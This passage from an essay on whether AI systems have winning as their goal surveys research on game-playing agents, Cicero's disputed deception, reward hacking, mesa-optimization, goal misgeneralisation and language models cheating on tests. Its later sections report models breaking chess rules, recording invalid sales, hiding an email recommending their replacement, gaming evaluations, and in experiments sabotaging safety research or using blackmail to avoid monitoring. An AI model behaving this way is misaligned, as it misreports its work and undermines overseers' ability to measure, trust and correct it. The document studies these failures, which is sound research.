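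Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. Their self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a network that imitated human players, they struggled to match the score of an agent that also imitated people. In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In another, they would walk only one way around a loop and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

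The team also trained an agent with a model of human play as its partner. In games with 60 real people, this agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

### Unfamiliar partners since 2020

Researchers have since improved both the partners and the tests. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. Its agent CoMeDi was the only one to beat the average score with an expert human partner, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer to adapt to its partner during play, so it doesn't have to know the right convention beforehand.

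Tests with people are expensive, so many studies now use networks that imitate them. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, using imitations trained on games from a public Hanabi site. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) examines which individual conventions such imitations preserve, since a program might score well with an imitation that has lost some of the conventions people use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies the same problem in language models. One of its games has two equally good conventions and a safe fallback, much like the levers.

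Ataraxos has set new records in Hanabi for teams of two to five players. Self-play can evidently produce excellent teams, but these records don't measure how well a program plays with strangers. Both 2026 Hanabi papers focus on diagnosing conventions and offer no new training method, which suggests that playing well with strangers is still an open problem.

### Seven players who need allies

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players competing for 34 supply centres. It is zero-sum overall, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third, and an attack often fails unless an ally's order matches it exactly. The minimax guarantee covers only two players. More players aren't always a problem in practice, since self-play alone produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players have few chances to cooperate.

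Bakhtin and colleagues trained a version of DORA for seven-player Diplomacy without messages. They tested it by placing one program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single copy would average a seventh of the score, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games.

| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's average score |
|---|---|---|
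| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

SearchBot's 1.1% shows that DORA was strong, but DORA had learned a way of playing that worked only among its own copies, and another run of the same method learned a different one. The program in the last row used almost the same training but started from networks trained on human games, and its candidate moves stayed human-like throughout training. It easily outperformed SearchBot among players that behaved like people.

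Meta's Cicero, which also negotiates in ordinary language, kept close to human play on purpose. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, warn that when a game involves cooperation, self-play without human data may not work well with people even with unlimited computation. Cicero predicts what each player i will do by assuming that the player maximises

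u_i − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

The first term is the player's expected result. D_KL measures how far the player's policy π_i departs from τ_i, a policy that imitates human players, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Cicero kept τ_i fixed during self-play training to keep its play close to that of humans. DeepNash used a similar penalty but repeatedly updated its reference policy, so the penalty eventually led it to the equilibrium.

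Cicero applies a weaker version of the penalty to its own moves, with λ at 0.003. Suppose people would play one move half the time and another once in 200. If Cicero measures results as shares of the game's total score, the rare move's expected share must be about 1.4 percentage points higher before Cicero ranks it above the common one.

In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. But it did not learn only by trying to win. Its language model learned from text on the internet and from human players' messages, and its training penalised play unlike a human's.

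### Did Cicero deceive people?

Lying is common in Diplomacy, but Meta described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Cicero first plans its own move and a move for the person it is talking to, then writes a message that fits the plan. The researchers trained it to match messages to plans using games in which they estimated that the players had not lied about their orders.

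Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed the description in *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England to help defend those waters, and told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. In another exchange, after a technical fault had kept Cicero offline for a while, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

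Meta's account shows how broken promises could arise without a plan to lie. Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, so an offer that matched its plan when sent may not match its move at the end of the turn. Its plans for later turns come from a network that imitates people, so nothing commits it to a promise about the next game year. Cicero also blocks messages that would hurt its position, including some that would reveal an attack.

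Whether Cicero was honest therefore depends partly on what "honest" means. Its messages usually matched its current plan, which supports Meta's claim in a narrow sense. But people who rely on an ally care about what the ally does later, and Cicero had no mechanism for keeping its word. The North Sea promise is harder to excuse, because Cicero had already agreed to the opposite.

### When the score is not the aim

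All these games have a score that defines success. Elsewhere, designers often have to choose a score for something they can't measure directly, and a system that maximises that score may miss the aim. The standard example comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. People play the game to finish the race quickly, but it awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the reward, expecting them to reflect progress in the race.

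The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It drove in circles to hit them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Training had succeeded in raising the score, but the score was a poor measure of racing well. This is an early case of reward hacking, which language models now show as well.

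A stand-in score can still be useful if it is phased out before training ends. Carroll and colleagues gave their cooks small rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot, because untrained cooks would hardly ever serve a soup by accident. They reduced these rewards to zero during training, so by the end only served soups counted.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*), the score matched the aim well. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the reverse. Through self-play, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place.

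Seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, because the simulation let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. Some hiders got rid of ramps by forcing them through the outer walls. These agents were winning under the simulator's rules, but the researchers had imagined a game with ordinary physics. The mismatch came from the simulated physics, so a better score for hiding would not have removed it.

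Go has neither gap. Its rules settle who won every finished game, and there is no further fact about the winner that the score could miss. The simulation is also exact, because only the position of the stones, whose turn it is and the history of the game matter, whether on a screen or a wooden board. The closest thing to an exception is the passing trick that beat KataGo. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, so by custom KataGo had won, but it had lost under the rules it was playing by. The rules define only winning, so Wu gave KataGo a second term to maximise.

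## Does a system trained to win have winning as its goal?

Kissinger's claim that AI "knows only one purpose: to win" conflicts with his earlier claim that AI "establishes its own objectives". If people gave the machine its purpose, the machine didn't establish it. Kissinger also says that AI will probably win "any game assigned to it", which leaves the choice of aim to people. The conflict arises partly because "purpose" can mean the signal that trained a program, the number the program maximises while it plays, or an aim that the program itself holds.

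### Training signal, search and aim

AlphaZero's network learned from game results and from the move probabilities of its own search. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, so neither signal can change the program. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that a system whose training has ended only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning from results while they act.

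During play, AlphaZero maximises a number in its tree search. The search spends most of its simulations on moves with high predicted results. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), after the first few moves of a training game the program plays the move the search visited most. Programmers wrote this procedure and can change it without changing the network, as the SAI team did when it stopped its program from playing slack moves.

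But KataGo can predict a win in a game it goes on to lose. Its search was successfully maximising its estimated chance of winning while it built a doomed ring of stones.

The policy network on its own has no programmed step that compares moves by how often they win. If, after training, someone deleted the code that scores finished games, the network alone would play exactly as before. The full program would hardly change in the opening, where its simulations rarely reach the end of a game, but it would play worse near the end, where it relies on exact results. So if the network alone has the aim of winning, it must have acquired that aim in training.

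*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) uses Daniel Dennett's standard, by which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The goal doesn't have to be written anywhere inside the system. AlphaZero easily meets this standard in most positions, because someone who can't guess any of its moves can still predict that it will beat them.

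In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses cases that this description doesn't fit. When AlphaGo's search finds that every move loses, it picks more or less at random and sets no traps, because the search assumes the opponent will answer them correctly. In other positions it makes a mistake and loses. Russell says its behaviour might also fit a machine that wants to give its opponent an exciting game. He prefers to call AlphaGo the result of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward.

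The program's mistakes are poor evidence that it lacks the goal of winning, since a chess beginner also tries to win and usually fails. Its play in lost positions is better evidence, because a person who wanted to win would still try something, such as setting a trap. But this evidence is also weak if the program sets no traps only because it predicts they would fail.

### Does reward become the goal?

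Textbooks usually define reinforcement learning as learning to act to maximise a reward, and Zahavy and colleagues describe it the same way. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that this definition gives the wrong idea of what training produces. In his view, reward changes a system, but the system need not adopt reward as its goal.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which dealt with rubbish, bins and gripping and did not have to involve the button. If the robot later works out that the button changes its parameters, it still has no reason to press the button, because training has given it a tendency to put rubbish in bins. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing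 the task without getting the reward.

One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should end up with systems that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, yet few people have that as their aim. (This comparison is popular on several sides of the debate, and it is only an analogy. Evolution acts on brains indirectly, through DNA, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters directly.)

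A second objection is based on theorems that guarantee that certain learning methods end with a policy that maximises reward. These theorems assume that the system tries every action in every situation often enough. No Go program can do that, and Turner argues that a real-world robot would destroy itself if it tried.

For games, the most important objection is that the answer depends on the system's design. Turner wrote mainly about systems in which a trained network picks actions directly. AlphaZero's search compares moves by their expected result, so it seems fair to say that the whole program optimises that result. But that result is the predicted outcome of a game on the board, not the +1 that a training program records. Turner did not expect a tree search with a learned evaluation to pursue reward for its own sake. In Go, the only way to get the +1 is to win, so the two always occur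 together anyway.

### Could training produce a goal of its own?

Turner's argument is about what reward doesn't do. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already asked what might develop instead, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what people optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal. A system has a goal in their sense only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

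Gradient training is such a search, since it looks for parameters with a low loss. The network it finds might contain a search too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and write the relationship as

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the first line, training picks the parameters θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the training objective, O_base. In the second, the network arrives at its policy by maximising an objective of its own, O_mesa. Training scores only the policy, so it can't distinguish between internal objectives that produce the same behaviour. Suppose the reward is for lighting a lamp, and the only way to light it is to press a button, which always works after ten seconds. A network whose objective is the light and one whose objective is pressing the button will behave identically.

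Why would a network learn to search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N situations that each need a different solution. It can tune the network's response to each situation, or it can build a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation, at a one-off cost of f(x). Each situation then gets

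(P − f(x)) / N + x

With invented values of P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice for 10 situations is x = 5, which gives 102.5 bits per situation, almost all from tuned responses. For 40 situations, the best choice is x = 20, which gives 35 bits per situation, 20 of them from search. Learning to search is therefore more useful when the task is more varied.

Chess and Go are varied in this way, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best programs had a search written by hand. They guessed that a network trained to play chess well without one would have to learn something like it. Later findings partly support this guess. Leela's network represents moves that it has not yet played, and a Sokoban network forms and revises plans although nobody programmed a search into it. But those experiments looked for plans and future moves, and did not identify an objective inside the network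 that scores the plans, which the definition also requires. Strong play does not prove that a network searches internally either, and that includes the play of the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates instead of its own wins.

Hand-written search makes learned search less useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has the right objective. AlphaZero's value network still had to learn what a winning position looks like. Hubinger and colleagues warn that training does not fully determine a learned model of the objective in situations unlike those in training. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones fits this warning well, though it is at least as natural to call it a misjudgement as a different goal.

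Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their case is speculative. They gave theoretical reasons but no example, said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and noted that nobody has a precise general definition of an optimizer. Turner criticises a common plan for making AI safe, which is to write down what people want as a loss, train a system on it, and make minimising that loss the system's only goal. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a notice from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, summarises his view that every step contains either a serious and needless difficulty or a needless assumption. A Go network, for instance, could play very well using many habits, such as defending weak groups and attacking thin ones, even if no part of it has winning as its only goal.

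The two sides agree that a training signal doesn't automatically become the system's goal. They disagree about whether to expect a single internal objective that the system searches for ways to fulfil, or many tendencies that each helped earn reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

Koch and colleagues tested what an agent does when its reward no longer coincides with something that always accompanied it in training. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for picking up a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right end, so the agent got the coin exactly when it reached the end. It therefore could not learn from the reward which of the two was being rewarded.

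The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different aim from the one it was trained for. In *coinrun videos*, a set of randomly chosen recordings, such an agent reaches the end and waits there until time runs out, scoring zero.

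Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and give exact rates. Their trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, which sounds like a partial success. But a simple program that randomly alternated between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 points is small enough to come from its greater skill at staying alive. In one recorded case it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Armstrong and colleagues wanted to promote their company's own training method, but this part of the work doesn't depend on it. They also note that their scores differ from those in the original experiment, which used another baseline.)

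Even "reach the end" doesn't quite describe the agent's goal. Like AlphaZero, the agent had a policy and a value output, which the paper calls the critic. Koch and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level, and that adding or removing the coin made no noticeable difference. When they made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to favour the wall, the policy had learned to move right, and neither had learned to favour the coin. It isn't clear which, if either, is the goal of the whole agent.

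Nothing in training showed that the coin mattered, so the test could seem unfair. Koch and colleagues accept the premise but say this is the problem, because in complicated environments many things will go along with the reward. In this game, though, putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

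In a second experiment, an agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This experiment is harder to dismiss as unfair than the first, because picking up a key never earned a reward by itself in training, which was evidence that keys were only a means.

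Koch and colleagues say that their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, since an agent that always moves right needs no internal search. But the results show that a system can learn a different aim even when its reward is exactly what the designers intended. Something similar may happen in chess, where protecting one's king usually goes along with winning. Leela's network sometimes chose a safe move over a winning one that its earlier layers had already favoured.

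### Why the objective stays on the board

AlphaZero is trained only to win, but it can't plan to cheat, threaten its opponent or cut the power when it is losing, because its model of the world contains only positions and legal moves. In that model, no sequence of moves leads to a distracted opponent or an altered scoreboard, so the search can never give either a high value.

Russell makes the same point about AlphaGo. Its world consists of 361 points that are empty or hold a stone, and all it can do is place another stone. It has no information about the computer it runs on, the code that decides who has won, or, during self-play, the fact that its opponent is a copy of itself.

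So the program is harmless because its model is limited, not because of its objective. To show this, Russell imagines a far more intelligent AlphaGo built to maximise its reward signal. It considers where its opponent's moves come from and works out that there must be a computer and people outside the game. It then uses patterns of stones to communicate with the people and persuades them to give it a reward of +1 all the time.

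This story assumes a system that seeks the reward signal itself, and Turner denies that training normally produces one. It also requires a very different design from AlphaGo's. In self-play, results depend only on what happens on the board, so learning about the computer would never improve the network's predictions, and gradient training would not push the network towards it. More training of the same kind would produce a better Go player that still learned nothing about the world outside the game. This changes quickly when a system's actions can affect more than the game, as the hide-and-seek agents showed by exploiting flaws in their simulator.

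### People who play to win

Kissinger contrasts the machine's one purpose with the "varied, layered purposes" of human players. Philosophers of games describe these layers more exactly. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but uses clubs instead, accepting the rules because they make golf possible.

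C. Thi Nguyen built on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes achievement play, in which people value winning, from striving play, in which they take up the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Someone may refuse to read a strategy guide because it would spoil their close games with a friend, and still try as hard as they can to win each one. If they valued winning itself, they would read the guide. Nguyen also points to party games like Twister, where falling over is fun only if everyone is really trying not to.

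If Nguyen is right, Kissinger has misplaced the difference between people and machines. During a game, a striving player can be as single-minded as any program. A person's motives are layered because people have reasons for playing beyond winning, and they can drop the aim of winning when the game is over or when the other player is a child in tears. AlphaZero never adopted its aim and cannot drop it. The further reasons belonged to its designers at DeepMind, who used winning at Go as a means to learn about general learning methods.

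KataGo's score term doesn't add a layer of this kind, because its search maximises both winning and score, and neither is a reason for the other. KataGo also doesn't accept the rules in the way Suits requires, because its code only lets it choose legal moves.

### Does understanding a game require caring about it?

Some philosophers think this lack of involvement also means that a machine doesn't understand the game. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation that today's AI does, from judgment, which requires a commitment to getting the world right.

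Their argument for this is that to understand something, a thinker must be able to be wrong about it, and so must distinguish how things seem from how they are. Haugeland often used chess as his example. A player who sees a knight apparently move in a straight line has to look again, correct the move or stop treating what they see as chess. Haugeland held that this takes a commitment to the standards of the game, because someone who didn't care about the conflict would have no reason to resolve it.

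Someone can have this commitment without wanting to win. A parent who lets a child win at chess and an arbiter who has grown bored with the game both understand it, because they still insist that knights move correctly. A cheat may badly want to win while caring little about the rules. So even if Haugeland is right, a program doesn't need winning as its goal to understand Go.

The first part of the argument is plausible, and some chess networks do badly by its standard. The network that Mészáros and colleagues tested sometimes made illegal moves on unfamiliar boards and had no way of rejecting them. AlphaZero can't make illegal moves, because its programmers only let it choose among legal ones.

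The claim that understanding requires caring about errors, as well as correcting them, has much less support. A programmer could easily add a check that rejects an impossible position and looks at the board again. Haugeland would reply that the standard still belongs to the programmer, since nothing is at stake for the machine. But on Mollo and Millière's account, training can set the standard for when an internal state is wrong, whatever any programmer thinks. Haugeland and Smith would need to show why a system that detects and corrects such errors still lacks understanding if it doesn't care about them. They would need a reason other than that nothing matters to the system, since that only restates that it doesn't care.

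## Do other AI systems pursue one fixed objective?

Kissinger asked whether all AI is as single-minded as the Go programs he had seen. Language models, the form of AI most people now use, aren't single-minded in the way AlphaZero is. AlphaZero's programmers decided what counts as success before training began, and its opponents can't change that. With the same parameters, a language model will try to win a chess game, lose one convincingly to a child or write a poem about chess, depending on what the user types.

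But developers also use scores to train language models, and some models have cheated to raise their scores. How far Kissinger's worry applies to language models depends on what each stage of training rewards.

### From predicting text to following requests

The first stage is text prediction. The network reads a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or part of one. Its loss is

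l = −log p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose a text continues "The bishop takes the knight". If the network gave "knight" a probability of 0.1, the loss at that point is about 2.3. Raising the probability to 0.2 lowers the loss to about 1.6.

This objective is the same for every sentence, but it doesn't favour any of the aims people have when they write. To predict a chess column, a love letter and a fraudster's email, the network has to continue each as its writer would. AlphaGo's first stage of training was similar, and if it had used games between beginners, AlphaGo would have learned to make beginners' mistakes.

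In the second stage, developers tune the model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to raise

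E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and π is the model's current policy. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes departures from π₀, the model as it was before this stage, much as Cicero's penalty applies to departures from human play.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests. The reward might be 1 for success and 0 for failure. This stage is closer to a win objective than the others are, but a test can give the wrong result, unlike the rules of Go.

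As with AlphaZero, the model's parameters stay fixed after training. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request are just more input text.

| Stage | What developers fix | What the model learns | What the request does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The loss and the collection of text | To continue many kinds of writing | Nothing, as there are no requests yet |
| Preference tuning | The comparisons, the reward model and the penalty | Which answers people prefer | Changes which answer scores well |
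| Checkable tasks | The tasks and the program that checks them | Ways of reaching answers that pass | Sets the problem to solve |
| Use | The parameters and standing instructions | Nothing lasting | Sets the task |

Even when developers train a model on a single reward function, what earns the reward depends on the request. A good poem scores low if the user asked for working code. So the user chooses the task, but the model's habits, such as flattering the user or cutting corners, come mainly from training.

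### Can one number stand for every purpose?

Some researchers think a single objective is not a limitation. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Reward is enough* (2021) goes further and proposes that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Sutton wrote it with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo.

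"Reward is enough" argues that in a rich environment, even a simple reward calls for many abilities. A squirrel that only needs to keep hunger away still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and watch for rivals. AlphaZero is a smaller example, as it learned about king safety and material because they helped it win. If this is right, Kissinger could be correct that AI has one purpose but wrong that this makes it narrow.

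Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that agents may maximise reward but deny that the reward can always be a single number. Silver and his co-authors had written that one number can represent weighted combinations of several objectives, and had treated methods that keep objectives separate as solutions for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues want keeping them separate to be the normal approach, partly because they think a powerful system that maximises a single number would be unsafe.

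A weighted sum of scores can rule out a balanced option whatever the weights are. In an invented example, a taxi company scores three ways of driving from 0 to 10, first for safety and then for speed. Cautious driving gets (10, 0), fast driving (0, 10) and balanced driving (4, 4). If the weight on safety is w and the weight on speed is 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the weights is always at least 0.5, so either cautious or fast driving always totals at least 5 and beats balanced driving. Yet a company that wants trips to be both tolerably safe and tolerably fast would choose balanced driving.

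The company could still use a single number if it scored each trip by the lower of its two marks, which gives 0, 0 and 4. But then it can't add up rewards as the trip goes along. Suppose the first half of a trip earns (4, 0) and the second half (0, 4). The lower mark is 0 in each half but 4 for the whole trip, so the value of driving fast in the second half depends on how the taxi drove in the first.

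Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when such problems arise. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. **Completeness.** Any two options can be compared, even if the verdict is that they are equally good. Someone who has no way of weighing justice against mercy doesn't meet this condition.
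2. **Transitivity.** Preferences don't run in a circle.
3. **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. **Continuity.** If someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same experience before two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but can't reverse it or create a new one.

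When all five hold, there is a reward r and a discount γ, between 0 and 1, such that

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here u is the value of a history, t is its first step and h is the rest. In the equation, each step adds its own reward regardless of what came before. Scoring a trip by its lower mark breaks the fifth condition. If only the first four hold, one can still define a reward as the change in value at each step, but computing it may require remembering the whole history.

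A goal with a hard limit can break the third condition. Suppose the taxi company wants as much profit as possible, provided that its trips are on time on average. Route A earns 1 and arrives on time, route B earns 3 and arrives a minute late, and route C earns 0 and arrives a minute early. The company prefers A to B because B is late. But it prefers a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C, because the first earns 1.5 on average and is still on time on average, while the second earns only 0.5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with such limits don't always fit the hypothesis.

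*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives other tasks that no reward based only on the present situation can express. Bowling and colleagues discuss one in which an agent must go left at one of two junctions and right at the other. Giving the agent a memory of its first turn solves this problem.

Both sides of the debate are partly right, because a single number can express far more than "win", but not every aim that people might reasonably have. The theorem is about goals and doesn't show that a system adopts the reward it was trained on. It also applies to people. Someone who plays Go for company, mental exercise and the occasional win would count as maximising one number if their preferences met the five conditions.

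### Cheating at chess and at other tasks

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, put language models in much the same position as Kissinger's game programs. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a strong chess engine. Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, often cheated without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

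This is reward hacking, as in the *CoastRunners* boat race, but here the aim of winning came from an instruction rather than a training signal. Some of the models broke the rules of chess to try to win, which AlphaZero cannot do.

A model that cheats in one strange situation may behave well in ordinary ones. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that the chess study used a single toy setting. They built eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one.

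Some settings have a built-in control. A model might ignore the email because it looks like an advertisement, so the researchers also sent a version that recommended replacing a different assistant, for the messaging program Slack. Only extra hiding of the first version counted as cheating. (They recorded a negative difference as zero, so chance variation can slightly raise these rates but never lower them below zero.)

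Every leading model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced these, but the comparison shows that systems of the same general kind can differ a lot in how often they cheat.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding. The second model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would turn a rate of 10% into 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

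This is good evidence that the third stage of training makes cheating more common, but part of the increase may come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. They also can't tell whether the later models learned to cheat from loopholes in their training tasks or from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

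Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the cheating.

Instructions made a larger difference. In the sales setting, telling models not to record invalid sales nearly eliminated cheating. In a data-entry setting where one task description was missing, allowing models to skip an impossible task reduced the cheating rate to below 3% for every model except Grok, which still cheated 7% of the time. The instructions helped much less in the coding settings.

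A system that pursued only its score would have no reason to follow an instruction that lowered it. Most of these models did follow such instructions in some settings, so they don't fit Kissinger's description. But they cheated when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and a developer can't list every form of it in advance.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

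METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy that the task forbade. The result depended almost entirely on what happened to these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
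| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. The first may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The last may be far too high, because the model might have failed some of them if it hadn't cheated. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for an estimate of this size. METR judged from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

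METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that the company would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model seemed to behave much better, since that model might have learned to hide its cheating. In August 2026, METR reported that a group of OpenAI agents seemed focused mainly on how their evaluation's scorer worked.

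### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that models which had learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks also misbehaved in more serious ways. The models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Telling the models during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour.

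Researchers call this inoculation prompting. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both findings with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They told the model about loopholes and gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail. The control used the same environment with the loopholes closed. Each condition had five training runs.

The researchers then measured misconduct in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could increase its own influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. A third test used another AI model to look for bad behaviour in a wide range of conversations. The researchers combined the results into a single score, with higher scores indicating worse behaviour.

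Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat but not in runs where it never learned to, so reinforcement learning by itself wasn't the cause. The five models that cheated without inoculation finished with scores between 0.25 and 0.36.

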